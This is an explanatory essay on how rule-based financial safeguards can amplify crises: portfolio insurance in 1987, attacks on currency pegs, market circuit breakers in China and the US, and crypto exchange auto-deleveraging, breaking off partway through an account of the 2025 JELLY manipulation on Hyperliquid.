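A simpler formula, the constant-proportion rule, leads to the same pattern of selling. If the fund is worth $W$ and its floor is $F$, it holds

$$E=m(W-F)$$

in shares and the rest in cash. The difference $W-F$ is the cushion, and $m$ is the multiplier. A fund of 100 with a floor of 90 and a multiplier of 5 holds 50 in shares. If shares fall 10%, it loses 5 and is worth 95. The cushion is now 5, so the fund should hold 25 in shares. It still has 45, so it sells 20.

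The failure set is all portfolio values below 90. The backup set is all portfolios with at least 90 in cash and no shares, since a further fall in share prices cannot reduce their value. As with a Backup CBF, the intervention is gradual, so there is no single trigger point.

If shares fall by a fraction $x$ between two trades, the fund loses $Ex$, and the cushion shrinks to

$$(W-F)(1-mx).$$

The cushion stays positive as long as $x$ is below $1/m$, so with a multiplier of 5 the disturbance bound is a fall of 20% between one trade and the next. The fund can survive any number of smaller falls in a row, because it holds fewer shares after each one.

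On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. A fund worth 100 that began the day with 50 in those shares and could not trade until the close would have lost 11.3 and ended at 88.7, below its floor. If it could have traded after every 1% fall, it would have ended at about 92.7.

The guarantee thus assumes that prices move continuously, or at least do not jump too far, that the fund can always trade, and that its sales do not move the market. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, concludes that the crash undermined two preconditions of every programme, price continuity and low trading costs. He also concludes that most programmes still did not fall below their minimum returns, although many did worse than their users expected. The fall took a whole day, so many insurers could sell during it. Rubinstein, a founder of the Los Angeles firm, had a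 commercial interest in the product's reputation. If he is right, the larger question is how the selling affected everyone else.

### When the backup's own sales move the price

After a fall of $x$, the fund's shares are worth $E(1-x)$, but the rule allows it to keep only $E(1-mx)$. It must therefore sell the difference, $E(m-1)x$, which is 20 in the example.

Suppose that insured funds together hold a fraction $\phi$ of all shares, and that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by $\lambda$%. If news alone would cause a fall of $n$, the total fall is

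$$x=n+\lambda\phi(m-1)x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{n}{1-\lambda\phi(m-1)} .$$

With $\phi=2\%$, $m=5$ and $\lambda=5$, the product $\lambda\phi(m-1)$ is 0.4, and news that would have lowered prices by 6% on its own lowers them by 10%. The fund's cushion still runs out when prices fall by 20%, but news that would have lowered them by only 12% is now enough to cause that fall.

If insured funds hold 5% of all shares, the product is 1 and the formula has no finite answer. Each round of sales causes a fall that requires another round just as large, until the insurers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

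This can happen even if no fund is large. A manager who tested the rule on past prices would have found nothing wrong, because those prices came from a market with few insured funds. The size of the worst fall depended partly on how many other managers had installed the same backup controller, which nobody knew.

### Five days of selling

The decline began on Wednesday, 14 October, with news that the American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than the markets had expected and that members of Congress had announced a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The table gives the Task Force's figures for the next five trading days, in billions of dollars. The "traders" are firms and funds that tried to profit from short-term price movements, and a minus sign means they sold more than they bought. The stock exchange figures cover only large institutions and start on Thursday.

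| | Wed 14 | Thu 15 | Fri 16 | Mon 19 | Tue 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' sales of futures | 0.53 | 0.97 | 2.12 | 4.04 | 2.82 |
| Insurers' sales of shares | – | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Traders' net purchases of futures | −0.50 | +0.19 | +0.26 | +1.92 | +1.24 |
| Traders' net purchases of shares | – | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Change in the Dow, in points | −95 | −57 | −108 | −508 | +102 |

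By Friday evening the market was down about 10%, and portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the at least $12 billion that their formulas required. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. The Task Force estimates that the formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode.

Most insurers sold index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index such as the S&P 500. Futures were cheaper and faster to trade than hundreds of separate shares, and some insurers had no authority to sell anything else. When the insurers' selling pushed the futures price below the price of the shares, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, which lowered prices on the New York Stock Exchange too.

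On Monday, portfolio insurers accounted for more than 40% of futures trading, excluding trades by market makers on the exchange floor. Early that afternoon, the stock exchange's order system became so slow that many arbitrageurs stopped trading. Futures lost their main buyers and ended the day down 29%. The huge gap between futures and share prices then frightened buyers away from shares as well, because it suggested that shares would fall further.

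The Task Force attributes the insurers' mistake to an "illusion of liquidity". On an ordinary day, a fund could sell a large futures position without moving the price much, and each insurer planned as though that would still be true when all of them were selling.

### Sales that others do not recognise

Two months before the crash, Grossman (1987) warned in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* that copying a put by trading differs from buying one. If many investors buy puts for protection, the price of puts rises. The higher price discourages some investors from insuring, and other traders can see from it that they should keep money ready for a fall. Investors who copy puts by trading don't reveal their plans publicly in this way.

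His model has three dates. At the first, some fraction of investors adopts portfolio insurance, and other traders decide how much capital to keep free. At the second, news arrives and the insured investors trade. At the third, the price returns to the level that the news justifies. Traders can profit at the second date by buying shares that forced sales have made too cheap, but only with capital they kept free at the first. Suppose the insured investors must sell either $4 billion or $20 billion of shares, and traders set aside $12 billion because they do not know which. If the sales total $20 billion, the traders are $8 billion short, and the price has to fall until someone else buys.

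Grossman's traders misjudge how much selling is coming. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), investors also learn from prices. An investor who sees a price fall does not know whether the sellers have bad news or are following a formula. If he suspects bad news, he becomes less willing to buy, so the same sales cause a larger fall. This raises $\lambda$ in the formula above. If $\lambda$ goes from 5 to 12.5, the product reaches 1 with only 2% of the market insured. Gennotte and Leland conclude that prices can drop suddenly even when relatively few investors hedge and there is no significant news. Leland was another founder of the Los Angeles firm.

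The same confusion can occur when prices are rising, because insured funds then buy. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, analyse a market in which traders underestimate how many investors do this. The traders mistake these purchases for a sign of good news, and shares become overpriced. When they learn how much of the buying came from portfolio insurance, the price falls. On this account, insurance helped to cause the crash by inflating prices beforehand, and the fall was partly a correction.

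### Traders who sell first

Traders who do recognise a forced seller can make things worse. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) studies a market in which one large trader has to sell and the other large traders know it. Everyone else is a long-term investor who will hold more shares only at a lower price and does not try to profit from short-term swings.

Suppose two large traders hold 20 shares each, and the price starts at 100 and falls by 1 for every share they sell. If one has to sell everything and his rival does nothing, the price falls to 80 and the seller gets an average of 90 per share. If the rival sells all his shares at the same pace, the price falls to 60 and both get an average of 80. The rival then buys his 20 shares back at an average of 70 while the price rises from 60 to 80. He has made 200, and the forced seller has received 200 less than if the rival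 had done nothing.

Predatory trading works only because the large traders have limited capital. With unlimited capital, they would compete to buy the cheap shares, and the price would not fall so far. Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that predatory trading is profitable when the market is illiquid and the forced sale is large compared with what other traders can buy, and that it is most intense when there are few predators.

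They also show that predators can cause the distress they profit from. A portfolio insurer is an easy target because its rule makes it sell whenever the price falls. A trader who knows the rule can sell first, wait for the insurer to sell too, and buy back at the lower price. He can do this without unusual market power and within the market's rules.

The Task Force believed that aggressive traders in 1987 understood the insurers' strategies, could see that the insurers were behind with their sales, and could sell first in the hope of buying back more cheaply. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite this account as evidence for their model.

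The trading totals only weakly support the claim that traders sold ahead of the insurers. Traders as a group were net sellers of about $500 million of futures on Wednesday. On Thursday and Friday their sales and purchases of futures and shares almost balanced, and on Monday they were net buyers of about $1.5 billion. Traders who had sold ahead would also have bought on Monday, but only to replace what they had sold. The group bought far more than that, so it absorbed part of the insurers' selling. Individual firms may still have sold ahead. Four of them sold more than $600 million of shares on Friday, and daily totals do not show who sold first within a day.

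Grossman wants the market to know about mechanical sales in advance, and describes brokers who announced large futures orders beforehand so that buyers had time to gather. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, by contrast, see predatory trading as an argument against very strict disclosure rules. Both can be right, because an announcement helps if it reaches many buyers with money and time to act, and hurts if only a few large traders can use it. In 1987 professional traders could guess what the insurers had to sell, but most potential buyers could not, so the insurers may have been exposed to predatory trading without gaining the buyers an announcement might have attracted.

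### How much of the crash was due to insurance

Markets fell almost everywhere in October 1987. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compares 23 of them and finds that 19 fell by more than 20%. In local currencies, the American fall was the fifth smallest. It is hard to attribute the crash to American portfolio insurance when countries that used it much less did worse. Bertero and Mayer, in *Structure and Performance*, also compare 23 countries and generally find no evidence that the size of the fall depended on how a market was organised.

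Roll adds that several Asian markets fell sharply on 19 October before the United States did. This argument is weaker, because New York had already fallen by about 10% over the previous three trading days, while insurers were selling, and Asian investors had the weekend to consider that fall.

Grossman (1988), in *Program Trading and Market Volatility*, looked for a link between programme trading, in which computers send orders for whole baskets of shares, and volatility in ten months of daily data from the New York Stock Exchange. Days with heavy programme trading were not systematically more volatile. But programme trading includes much besides portfolio insurance, and the insurers mostly sold futures rather than shares. Feedback that becomes dangerous only after a large fall might also not show up in data from ordinary days.

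Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, argue that portfolio insurance is the only plausible explanation for the sequence and size of events. That is difficult to accept because markets fell worldwide. The timing within the American market is better evidence that portfolio insurance played a part. The Task Force describes repeated waves of futures sales by insurers, followed by arbitrage and falling share prices. On Tuesday, the Dow rose 125 points in the 45 minutes after the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, and lost almost 100 points in the half hour after insurers could sell there again.

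The recovery gives a rough idea of how much of the fall temporary selling pressure caused. The Dow lost 769 points between the close on 13 October and the close on 19 October, then settled between 1,900 and 2,000, 160 to 260 points above its lowest close. Between a fifth and a third of the loss was therefore short-lived, as Grossman's model would predict for forced sales. The rest lasted, and may have reflected a lower opinion of what shares were worth or the end of the overpricing that Jacklin and colleagues describe. Portfolio insurance probably made the American market fall faster and further, but shares would probably have fallen a long way without it.

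### Funds that rebalance today

Much larger funds now follow trading rules that others can predict, but most of these rules push prices in the opposite direction to portfolio insurance. A fund that keeps 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds has to sell shares after they rise and buy them after they fall, which tends to steady the market. If shares gain 10%, a fund of 100 grows to 106, with 66 in shares, and sells 2.4 to get back to 60%. If shares lose 10%, it buys 2.4, whereas the insured fund sells 20.

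*The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025) measures what predictable rebalancing costs funds. It uses daily futures prices from 1997 to 2023 to calculate how far a standard 60/40 portfolio would have drifted from its target. When shares are overweight by a typical amount (one standard deviation of the drift measure), share prices fall by about 0.17% over the next day. The effect disappears almost entirely within two weeks, which suggests that the funds' sales reflect little information about what shares are worth. The estimated cost is 0.08% a year, or $16 billion on $20 trillion of assets.

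The researchers also simulate a trader who buys or sells futures just ahead of the funds. The strategy would have earned high returns for its risk, but the simulation does not show how many people used it. Fisher College of Business' *Portfolio rebalancing and its unintended consequences* reports that the researchers asked public pension officials why they did not change their policies to avoid such traders. The officials replied that getting changes made was quite difficult.

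Parker (2026), in *Discussion of "The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing"*, finds the price effect credible but the evidence indirect, because Harvey and colleagues infer the funds' trades from past returns. Parker is also cautious about the statistical significance, because Harvey and colleagues chose some details of their signals by how well those signals predicted prices. He considers the cost small compared with what funds lose by keeping fixed targets in all market conditions.

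Harvey and colleagues find that funds could avoid most of the cost by rebalancing on random dates. A pension fund can do this because it loses little by waiting a few days, but a portfolio insurer cannot safely wait. With a multiplier of 5, its portfolio falls below its floor if shares drop by more than 20% before it sells.

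## Currency reserves and trading halts that others can anticipate

Traders in 1987 had to guess what the portfolio insurers would sell. A central bank that pegs its exchange rate is easier to predict, because it promises to exchange its currency for foreign money at a stated price. When people want to get rid of the currency, the bank keeps this promise by selling foreign money from its reserves. Those sales are its backup controller, and they can continue only while the reserves last. Stock exchanges also publish a limit, which is the size of the fall in prices that will make them suspend trading. In both cases, people who sell before the limit is reached can bring it closer.

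### Why an attack comes before the reserves run out

Paul Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) describes a typical crisis in which a country's reserves decline gradually, then a sudden attack takes the rest well before they would have run out at that rate. The model explains this without panic or conspiracy. Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified it in 1984, and Obstfeld's *The Logic of Currency Crises* (1994) gives a version that is easy to solve in logarithms.

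Let $s$ be the logarithm of the price of foreign currency, so that $s$ rises when the domestic currency loses value. Let $m$ be the logarithm of the money supply and $i$ the interest rate. If domestic prices move in step with the exchange rate, the demand for money is

$$m-s=-\alpha i .$$

Cash earns no interest, so people hold less of it when interest rates rise, and $\alpha$ measures how much less. Investors hold domestic bonds only if these pay the foreign interest rate $i^*$ plus the rate at which they expect the currency to lose value:

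$$i=i^*+\dot s .$$

One part of the money supply is backed by reserves. The other is domestic credit, which the central bank creates by lending, typically to a government that spends more than it collects. Let $d$ be the logarithm of domestic credit, and suppose $d$ grows at a constant rate $\mu$. While the peg holds, $s$ and $i$ do not change, so people want to hold the same amount of money. They exchange any extra money for foreign currency, and the reserves shrink by the same amount.

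Now suppose that speculators buy all the remaining reserves at once. Only domestic credit is left, so $m=d$. The currency floats and loses value at the rate $\mu$, which raises the interest rate to $i^*+\mu$. The exchange rate would then be

$$\tilde s=d+\alpha(i^*+\mu).$$

Economists call $\tilde s$ the shadow rate. The peg itself satisfies $\bar s=\bar m+\alpha i^*$, where the bars mark values under the peg. The two rates are equal when $\bar m-d=\alpha\mu$. The gap $\bar m-d$ measures the reserves. It starts at some value $g_0$, shrinks at the rate $\mu$ and reaches zero when the reserves are gone. The attack therefore comes at time

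$$T=\frac{g_0}{\mu}-\alpha .$$

An attack before $T$ would lose money, because the shadow rate would still be below the peg and the foreign currency the speculators had bought would fall in value. An attack after $T$ would bring an instant profit, so each speculator would try to buy just before the others. This competition moves the attack back to $T$, when the exchange rate does not jump.

If the gap is measured in hundredths, reserves of 10 back roughly 10% of the money supply. Draining at 2 a year, they would last five years if the market were passive. With $\alpha$ equal to one year, speculators instead attack at year 4 and take the last 2 units at once. Those 2 units match the fall in the demand for money. When the currency starts to lose 2% a year, the interest rate rises by two percentage points, so people want to hold 2% less money and exchange the surplus for the central bank's remaining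 reserves.

If the central bank starts with 20 units instead of 10, the attack comes at year 9, again with 2 units left. If it starts with 10 but the drain doubles to 4 units a year, the attack comes after a year and a half and takes 4 units. In their textbook, Feenstra and Taylor state the general rule that faster credit growth brings an earlier collapse and a larger final loss. If $\alpha$ is zero, people's demand for money does not depend on interest rates, and the reserves run out without any attack. If $\alpha$ is five years, speculators attack on the first day.

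The five-year estimate treats 2 units a year as a disturbance bound, but the bound holds only until speculators can profit by exceeding it. Reserves equal to the whole money supply would give a more robust guarantee, since nobody can exchange more money than exists. Argentina had such a system in the 1990s, with a dollar in reserve for every peso the central bank had issued. *Currency Crises* (Krugman, Rogoff et al., 1999) reports that speculators attacked the peso in 1995 anyway, presumably because they suspected that the government would give up the system to reduce unemployment. Argentina kept the peg through that attack, but suffered a banking crisis and a severe recession as a result, and abandoned it in January 2002.

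The simple model also assumes that everyone knows exactly how fast credit will grow. Flood and Garber let the growth vary at random. The date of the attack then becomes uncertain, and interest rates rise as the reserves decline, because investors want compensation for the growing risk of a collapse.

A more serious difficulty is that central banks usually sterilise attacks, which means they buy domestic bonds with newly created money to replace the money that speculators have handed in. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, conclude that sterilisation leaves the standard model unable to explain then-recent attacks. If the money supply stays at $\bar m$ after the attack, the shadow rate is $\bar s+\alpha\mu$, which is above the peg from the start. Speculators should then attack immediately, however large the reserves are, but many pegs have lasted for years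 under central banks that sterilise.

### Attacks that succeed because people expect them

The government in Krugman's original model never reacts. It keeps creating money, and the central bank sells reserves until it has none. Obstfeld objects that a rich country can borrow more reserves, raise interest rates or cut its deficit. In his account, a government abandons a peg when defending it does more harm than good. Speculators have to predict when the government will give up, and their predictions change how much harm the defense does.

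A simplified version of one of his models shows how. A government has a debt in its own currency equal to 40% of a year's output, which it must repay next year. It can raise taxes or devalue, which reduces the real value of the debt. It dislikes both, and chooses the tax rate $\tau$ and the loss in the currency's value $\varepsilon$ to minimise

$$\tau^2+\varepsilon^2+\text{a fixed cost of 0.03 if it devalues at all.}$$

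The fixed cost stands for the damage from breaking a promise. Foreign interest rates are zero.

If lenders trust the peg, they charge no interest. Repaying the whole debt from taxes costs $0.4^2=0.160$. The best devaluation, of about 14%, would cost 0.138 plus the fixed 0.03, or 0.168, so the government keeps the peg. If lenders instead expect the currency to lose 20% of its value, they demand 25% interest to get their money back, and the debt grows to 50% of output. Repaying it from taxes now costs 0.250. The best devaluation is now 20%, which costs 0.200 plus the fixed 0.03, or 0.230, so the government devalues by as much as the lenders expected.

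Both outcomes are possible with the same debt, the same government and fully rational lenders. With a fixed cost below about 0.022, the government would devalue even if lenders trusted it, and above 0.05 it would keep the peg whether or not they did. Krugman and colleagues describe the general pattern as a range of economic conditions where a crisis cannot happen, a range where it must, and a middle range where it may. Nobody knows how wide the middle range is. Obstfeld had already found, in the earlier paper *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, that even a permanently viable peg can collapse in this way.

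Long-term debt at a fixed interest rate would help this government, because a loss of confidence could not raise the interest on what it already owed. With short-term debt, it has to borrow again more often, and worried lenders can charge a higher rate each time. More reserves would not help, because the government never runs out of them.

Bordo and Schwartz reject the idea that crises are self-fulfilling. They reviewed crises under metallic standards and later pegs and concluded that an attack is bound to happen if a government's policies are inconsistent with its peg, and that doubts about the timing matter less. The dispute is hard to settle from the historical record because a peg that collapsed in the middle range looks afterwards much like one that was doomed. In both cases, the government had reasons to devalue.

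### Sterling in September 1992

Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) in 1990, committing to keep the pound within a range against other European currencies, in practice the German mark. Germany was spending heavily on reunification, and its central bank kept interest rates high to hold down inflation. Britain had to match those rates during a recession.

On 16 September 1992, after weeks of selling, the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and then to 15%, and left the ERM that evening. According to official figures that the Treasury released in 2005, reported in the Herald, the Bank of England sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September. The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) puts the resulting loss at £3.3 billion, measured at February 1994. Officials calculated this by comparing the actual value of the reserves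 with what it would have been without any intervention, according to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*. Another Treasury paper, *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993.

Krugman's original model fits these events poorly. Britain was not printing money to cover its deficit, could borrow foreign currency, and sterilised its purchases of pounds. The reserves still mattered enough that the government tried to hide how far they had fallen. *How John Major and Norman Lamont hid the cost* (Chapman, 2018) describes released papers in which the chancellor was "increasingly anxious" about the concealment. Hiding the level of reserves makes it harder for speculators to calculate how long a central bank can defend its currency, but it gives them no reason to believe that the government will endure high interest rates.

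Those rates might have to reach hundreds of percent a year. Suppose a speculator sees a 1 in 10 chance that the pound will lose 10% tomorrow. On average, he gains 1% by borrowing pounds today and selling them. Borrowing for a day at 15% a year costs him only 0.04%, so he loses little if the pound does not fall. To remove his expected profit, the rate would have to be about 365% a year. Krugman and colleagues suggest that small trading costs and the trouble of arranging credit may normally stop speculators from attacking at every hint of weakness.

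On the day Britain left the ERM, Sweden's central bank was charging 500% a year for overnight loans to defend its own peg, and the speculative attack subsided. Speculators returned in November. Obstfeld argues that by then the Swedish government was unwilling to tolerate more economic pain, and that Britain's exit had made abandoning the peg less embarrassing. This time the central bank raised rates only moderately, sold over 160 billion kronor of foreign currency in six days and let the krona float on 19 November. Because the state had borrowed heavily to replenish its reserves, Obstfeld treats their loss as a symptom of the collapse, not its cause.

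Both countries fit the model in which a government weighs costs, but it is less clear that either attack was self-fulfilling. Interest rates on the threatened currencies did not begin to rise relative to German ones until August 1992, so investors had not seen the crisis as inevitable. But Britain had strong reasons to leave. The Bank of England was able to cut interest rates by one percentage point later that September, according to its *Operation of monetary policy* (1992), and unemployment then fell fast without a rise in inflation. The investor George Soros quietly arranged about $15 billion of credit to bet against the pound, then sold openly to hasten its fall. Krugman and colleagues guess that he brought the exit forward by only a few weeks or months.

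### China's four days with a circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that stops all share trading after a large fall. American exchanges adopted one in 1988 in response to the crash of October 1987. A halt is meant to give investors time to learn what is happening and possible buyers time to find money. An exchange can always halt trading, since it needs no reserves to do so. But investors cannot sell during a halt, and they can anticipate it.

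China introduced its own trading halts at the start of 2016. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explains that trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5% in a day, and until the next day if the move reached 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January.

| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
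|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, pause begins | 13:12 | 09:42 |
| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 09:57 |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | about 13:34 | 09:58 |

Official notices give the times of the pauses, including HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) for Monday, and another HKEX notice gives Thursday's closing time. Monday's closing time can be worked out from Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), which reports that the index reached the 7% limit seven minutes after trading resumed, as trading volume hit its high for the day. Investors were hurrying to sell before the closure stopped them.

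On Thursday the market was open for only about 13 minutes in total, and the final fall took one minute. Late that evening, the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December. Analysts quoted by DW thought the rule had made investors more worried, because they feared being unable to sell.

The small gap between the two limits probably contributed, because after the first pause investors were only two percentage points from losing the chance to trade for the rest of the day. American rules pause trading for 15 minutes at a fall of 7% and again at 13%, and close the market only at 20%, which is 13 points beyond the first pause (People's Pundit Daily, 2020).

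*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that on both days the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. It also finds signs of a magnet effect, in which a nearby trigger point draws prices towards it. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies a small group of shares that hit their own upper daily price limits during the collapse. On one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt.

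Two days of trading are not enough to show how far the market would have fallen without the rule. Investors had reasons to sell on both mornings, and a market that has already lost 5% may well lose another 2% with or without the rule. The speed of the second closure suggests investors had learned from the first, but worse news on Thursday could also explain it.

### How a nearby halt can attract the price

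*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the news, calculating share prices in a market with a circuit breaker and in an otherwise identical market without one.

Investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. While the market is open, the optimists can sell as prices fall and repay their loans. During a halt they cannot sell, and a large enough loss would leave them unable to repay, so they must reduce their borrowing before the halt begins. To do this they sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. When trading stops, the price therefore reflects the pessimists' view, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth.

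Before that point, the price already includes the chance of a halt. Let $x$ be the price in a market without a circuit breaker, $q(x)$ the chance that trading will stop that day and $h$ the discount at which shares trade when it does. As a simplification of the model, suppose that the price with a circuit breaker is

$$P=x-h\,q(x).$$

Suppose shares closed at 100 yesterday, trading stops at 95, and the discount $h$ is 1. When $x$ is 97, the chance of a halt is 10% and shares trade at 96.9. Bad news then lowers $x$ to 96.5 and raises the chance of a halt to 50%, so shares trade at 96.0. The price has fallen by 0.9, when it would have fallen by 0.5 without the possibility of a halt. Good news of the same size would raise the price by at most 0.6, which is 0.5 from the news itself and 0.1 from removing the 10% chance of a halt.

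Volatility therefore increases near the trigger point, and sharp falls are larger than sharp rises. Wider swings make the price more likely to hit 95. The discount also makes a halt more likely, because trading stops when $x$ reaches 96, so news that justifies a fall of only 4% can set off a halt designed for falls of 5%. Chen and colleagues find all these effects in their full model, along with a jump in trading as the halt approaches.

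According to a version of their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker's effect on investors' overall welfare depends on why investors trade. A halt hurts people who trade to share risks but can protect people who are speculating irrationally. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that circuit breakers fare better in models where some investors know more than others. A pause can then help buyers find out whether prices fell because of bad news or, as in 1987, because of sales that followed a formula.

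### The four American halts of March 2020

Before March 2020, the American circuit breaker had stopped trading only once, on 27 October 1997, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread that March, it stopped trading four times in eight trading days, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each halt lasted 15 minutes and began after the S&P 500 index had fallen by 7%. The index did not go on to reach the 13% limit on any of those days, whereas both Chinese pauses led to a closure within minutes.

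Studies of these four days disagree about the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues report that their empirical analysis supports the model's predictions. But research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), using detailed records of trades and quotes, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect should have made them hurry. After trading resumed, returns stabilised on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The federation has an interest in the answer because it represents the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, but its study directly tests for the rush to sell that the theory predicts.

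The two findings may be compatible. If buyers also held back before a halt, a few ordinary sales could have moved prices a lot, and volatility would have risen without any rush. Chen and colleagues' prediction that trading increases near the trigger is harder to reconcile with traders holding back.

The MIT Golub Center describes similarly mixed evidence. Prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the 7% limit, but the center cites the New York Stock Exchange's observation that on three of the four days the market then stayed near that level for most of the rest of the day. If fear of the halt had pushed prices well below what investors thought shares were worth, prices should have recovered once another halt became less likely. They stayed low on those three days, which suggests that most of the fall reflected the news, though a small magnet effect could still have brought the halt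 forward by a few minutes.

Faster falls before a halt are weak evidence of a magnet effect, because the sample of four days includes only days when prices kept falling. A fairer test would include days when the market came close to the limit and turned back. Suppose the index is down 6%. If its next moves are equal in size and equally likely to be up or down, it has an even chance of being down 7% before it recovers to being down 5%. A magnet effect would raise that chance above one half. Large falls are rare and tend to come while bad news is still arriving, so a convincing estimate would need many more days than the United States has had.

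The American rule is also a weak test of the theory, because missing 15 minutes of trading is a small inconvenience for most investors and the discount $h$ should therefore be small. Reaching the Chinese limit of 7% could stop trading for several hours. The evidence from both countries fits a magnet effect that is strong when the market nears a long closure and weak or absent when it nears only a short pause.

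Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, has also questioned whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during a major fundamental shock, according to MIT Sloan. A pause can correct a fall caused by confusion or a temporary lack of buyers, but it cannot reduce the damage a pandemic does to companies.

Regulators could weaken the magnet effect by leaving more room between a short pause and a full closure, as the American rules do. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing halts on volatility instead of the price level, which reduces the effect in its model. Rushed selling also raises volatility, so investors might still trigger such a halt early, but they would no longer have a published price to sell ahead of.

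## Automatic liquidation on crypto exchanges in 2025

Crypto exchanges let people they often cannot identify bet many times their deposits. They can rarely pursue anyone who loses more than they deposited, so they rely on automatic rules to close failing positions before that happens and to decide who covers the loss if it does. In March 2025 a trader on the exchange Hyperliquid appears to have triggered these rules on purpose. In October a market-wide fall was enough to trigger them on many exchanges at once.

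### From margin to auto-deleveraging

Most of this trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, puts their volume on centralised exchanges at $58.5 trillion in 2024, over three times the volume of trading in the tokens themselves. Every contract has a buyer, who is long and gains when the price rises, and a seller, who is short and gains when it falls, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

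Margin is the money a trader has to keep in the account. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives the minimum as 1.25% to 16.7% of the position's value, depending on the token. If an account falls below its minimum, the exchange sends orders to the market to close the position, starting with a fifth of it if the position is worth more than $100,000.

If the account falls below two thirds of the minimum before these orders succeed, a fund called the liquidator vault can take over the position and the margin behind it. The vault is part of the Hyperliquidity Provider (HLP), a pool of users' deposits that trades on the exchange and shares out its profits and losses.

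In auto-deleveraging, the last resort, the exchange closes the positions of winning traders on the other side when an account's value becomes negative. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* describes a queue that starts with the traders who have the most profit and leverage. BitMEX, another exchange, uses an insurance fund first and begins auto-deleveraging only if that fund is too small.

Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys futures on 100 tokens at $100 each, with a minimum margin of 5%. The account is worth $100P-9{,}000$ dollars when the token price is $P$.

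| Price | Account value | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | $1,000 | The trader opens the position |
| $94.74 | $474 | The exchange starts selling in the market |
| $93.10 | $310 | The vault can take over |
| $90.00 | $0 | The deposit is gone |
| $88.00 | −$200 | Someone else has to bear $200 |

If the price jumps straight to $88, a trader who was short by the same amount has made $1,200, but the loser deposited only $1,000. Under BitMEX's rule, auto-deleveraging cancels the two positions against each other at $90, the price at which the loser's deposit ran out. The winner gets $1,000 instead of $1,200, so the exchange doesn't owe more than it has.

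For the whole exchange, let $e_i$ be the value of account $i$, counting both its deposit and its gains or losses. Gains and losses cancel, so the exchange holds the sum of all the $e_i$. It owes its users only the positive ones, which add up to more than this sum if any account is negative. The difference is the deficit,

$$D=\sum_i \max(-e_i,\,0),$$

and the exchange can pay everyone only if $D$ is no larger than its insurance fund. Margin rules and market sales are meant to keep $D$ at zero. The vault absorbs losses up to the size of its capital, and auto-deleveraging removes whatever deficit remains by reducing the winners' claims.

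Market sales work only if the disturbance stays within a bound. In the example, the price must not fall more than 5% between the trigger at $94.74 and the end of the sale, including any fall the sale itself causes. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) therefore focuses on the supply of waiting orders as a possible weak point of these exchanges, since it may be too small to absorb a large position. Auto-deleveraging needs no buyer and no price forecast, so its guarantee of solvency is much stronger, but it does not guarantee that winning traders keep their profits.

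### How the vault came to hold the JELLY short

JELLY is a memecoin, a token that people buy mainly to speculate. On 26 March 2025 all JELLY tokens together were worth about $10 million, according to OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025). That day one Hyperliquid account took a short position of about $4.1 million, and two others took long positions of $2.15 million and $1.9 million. Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025) treats the three accounts as a single coordinated operation.

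Someone with equal long and short positions gains nothing from a change in price, but profits from a rise if somebody else takes over the short position. OAK Research reports that the trader withdrew margin from the short account until it fell below the minimum. The exchange tried to close the position, found too few sellers of JELLY, and passed it to the vault. Arkham instead attributes the liquidation to a rising price. *Hyperliquid Attack by the Numbers* (2025), a community wiki page that lists the transactions, supports OAK Research's account because it shows the withdrawal request 43 seconds before the liquidation.

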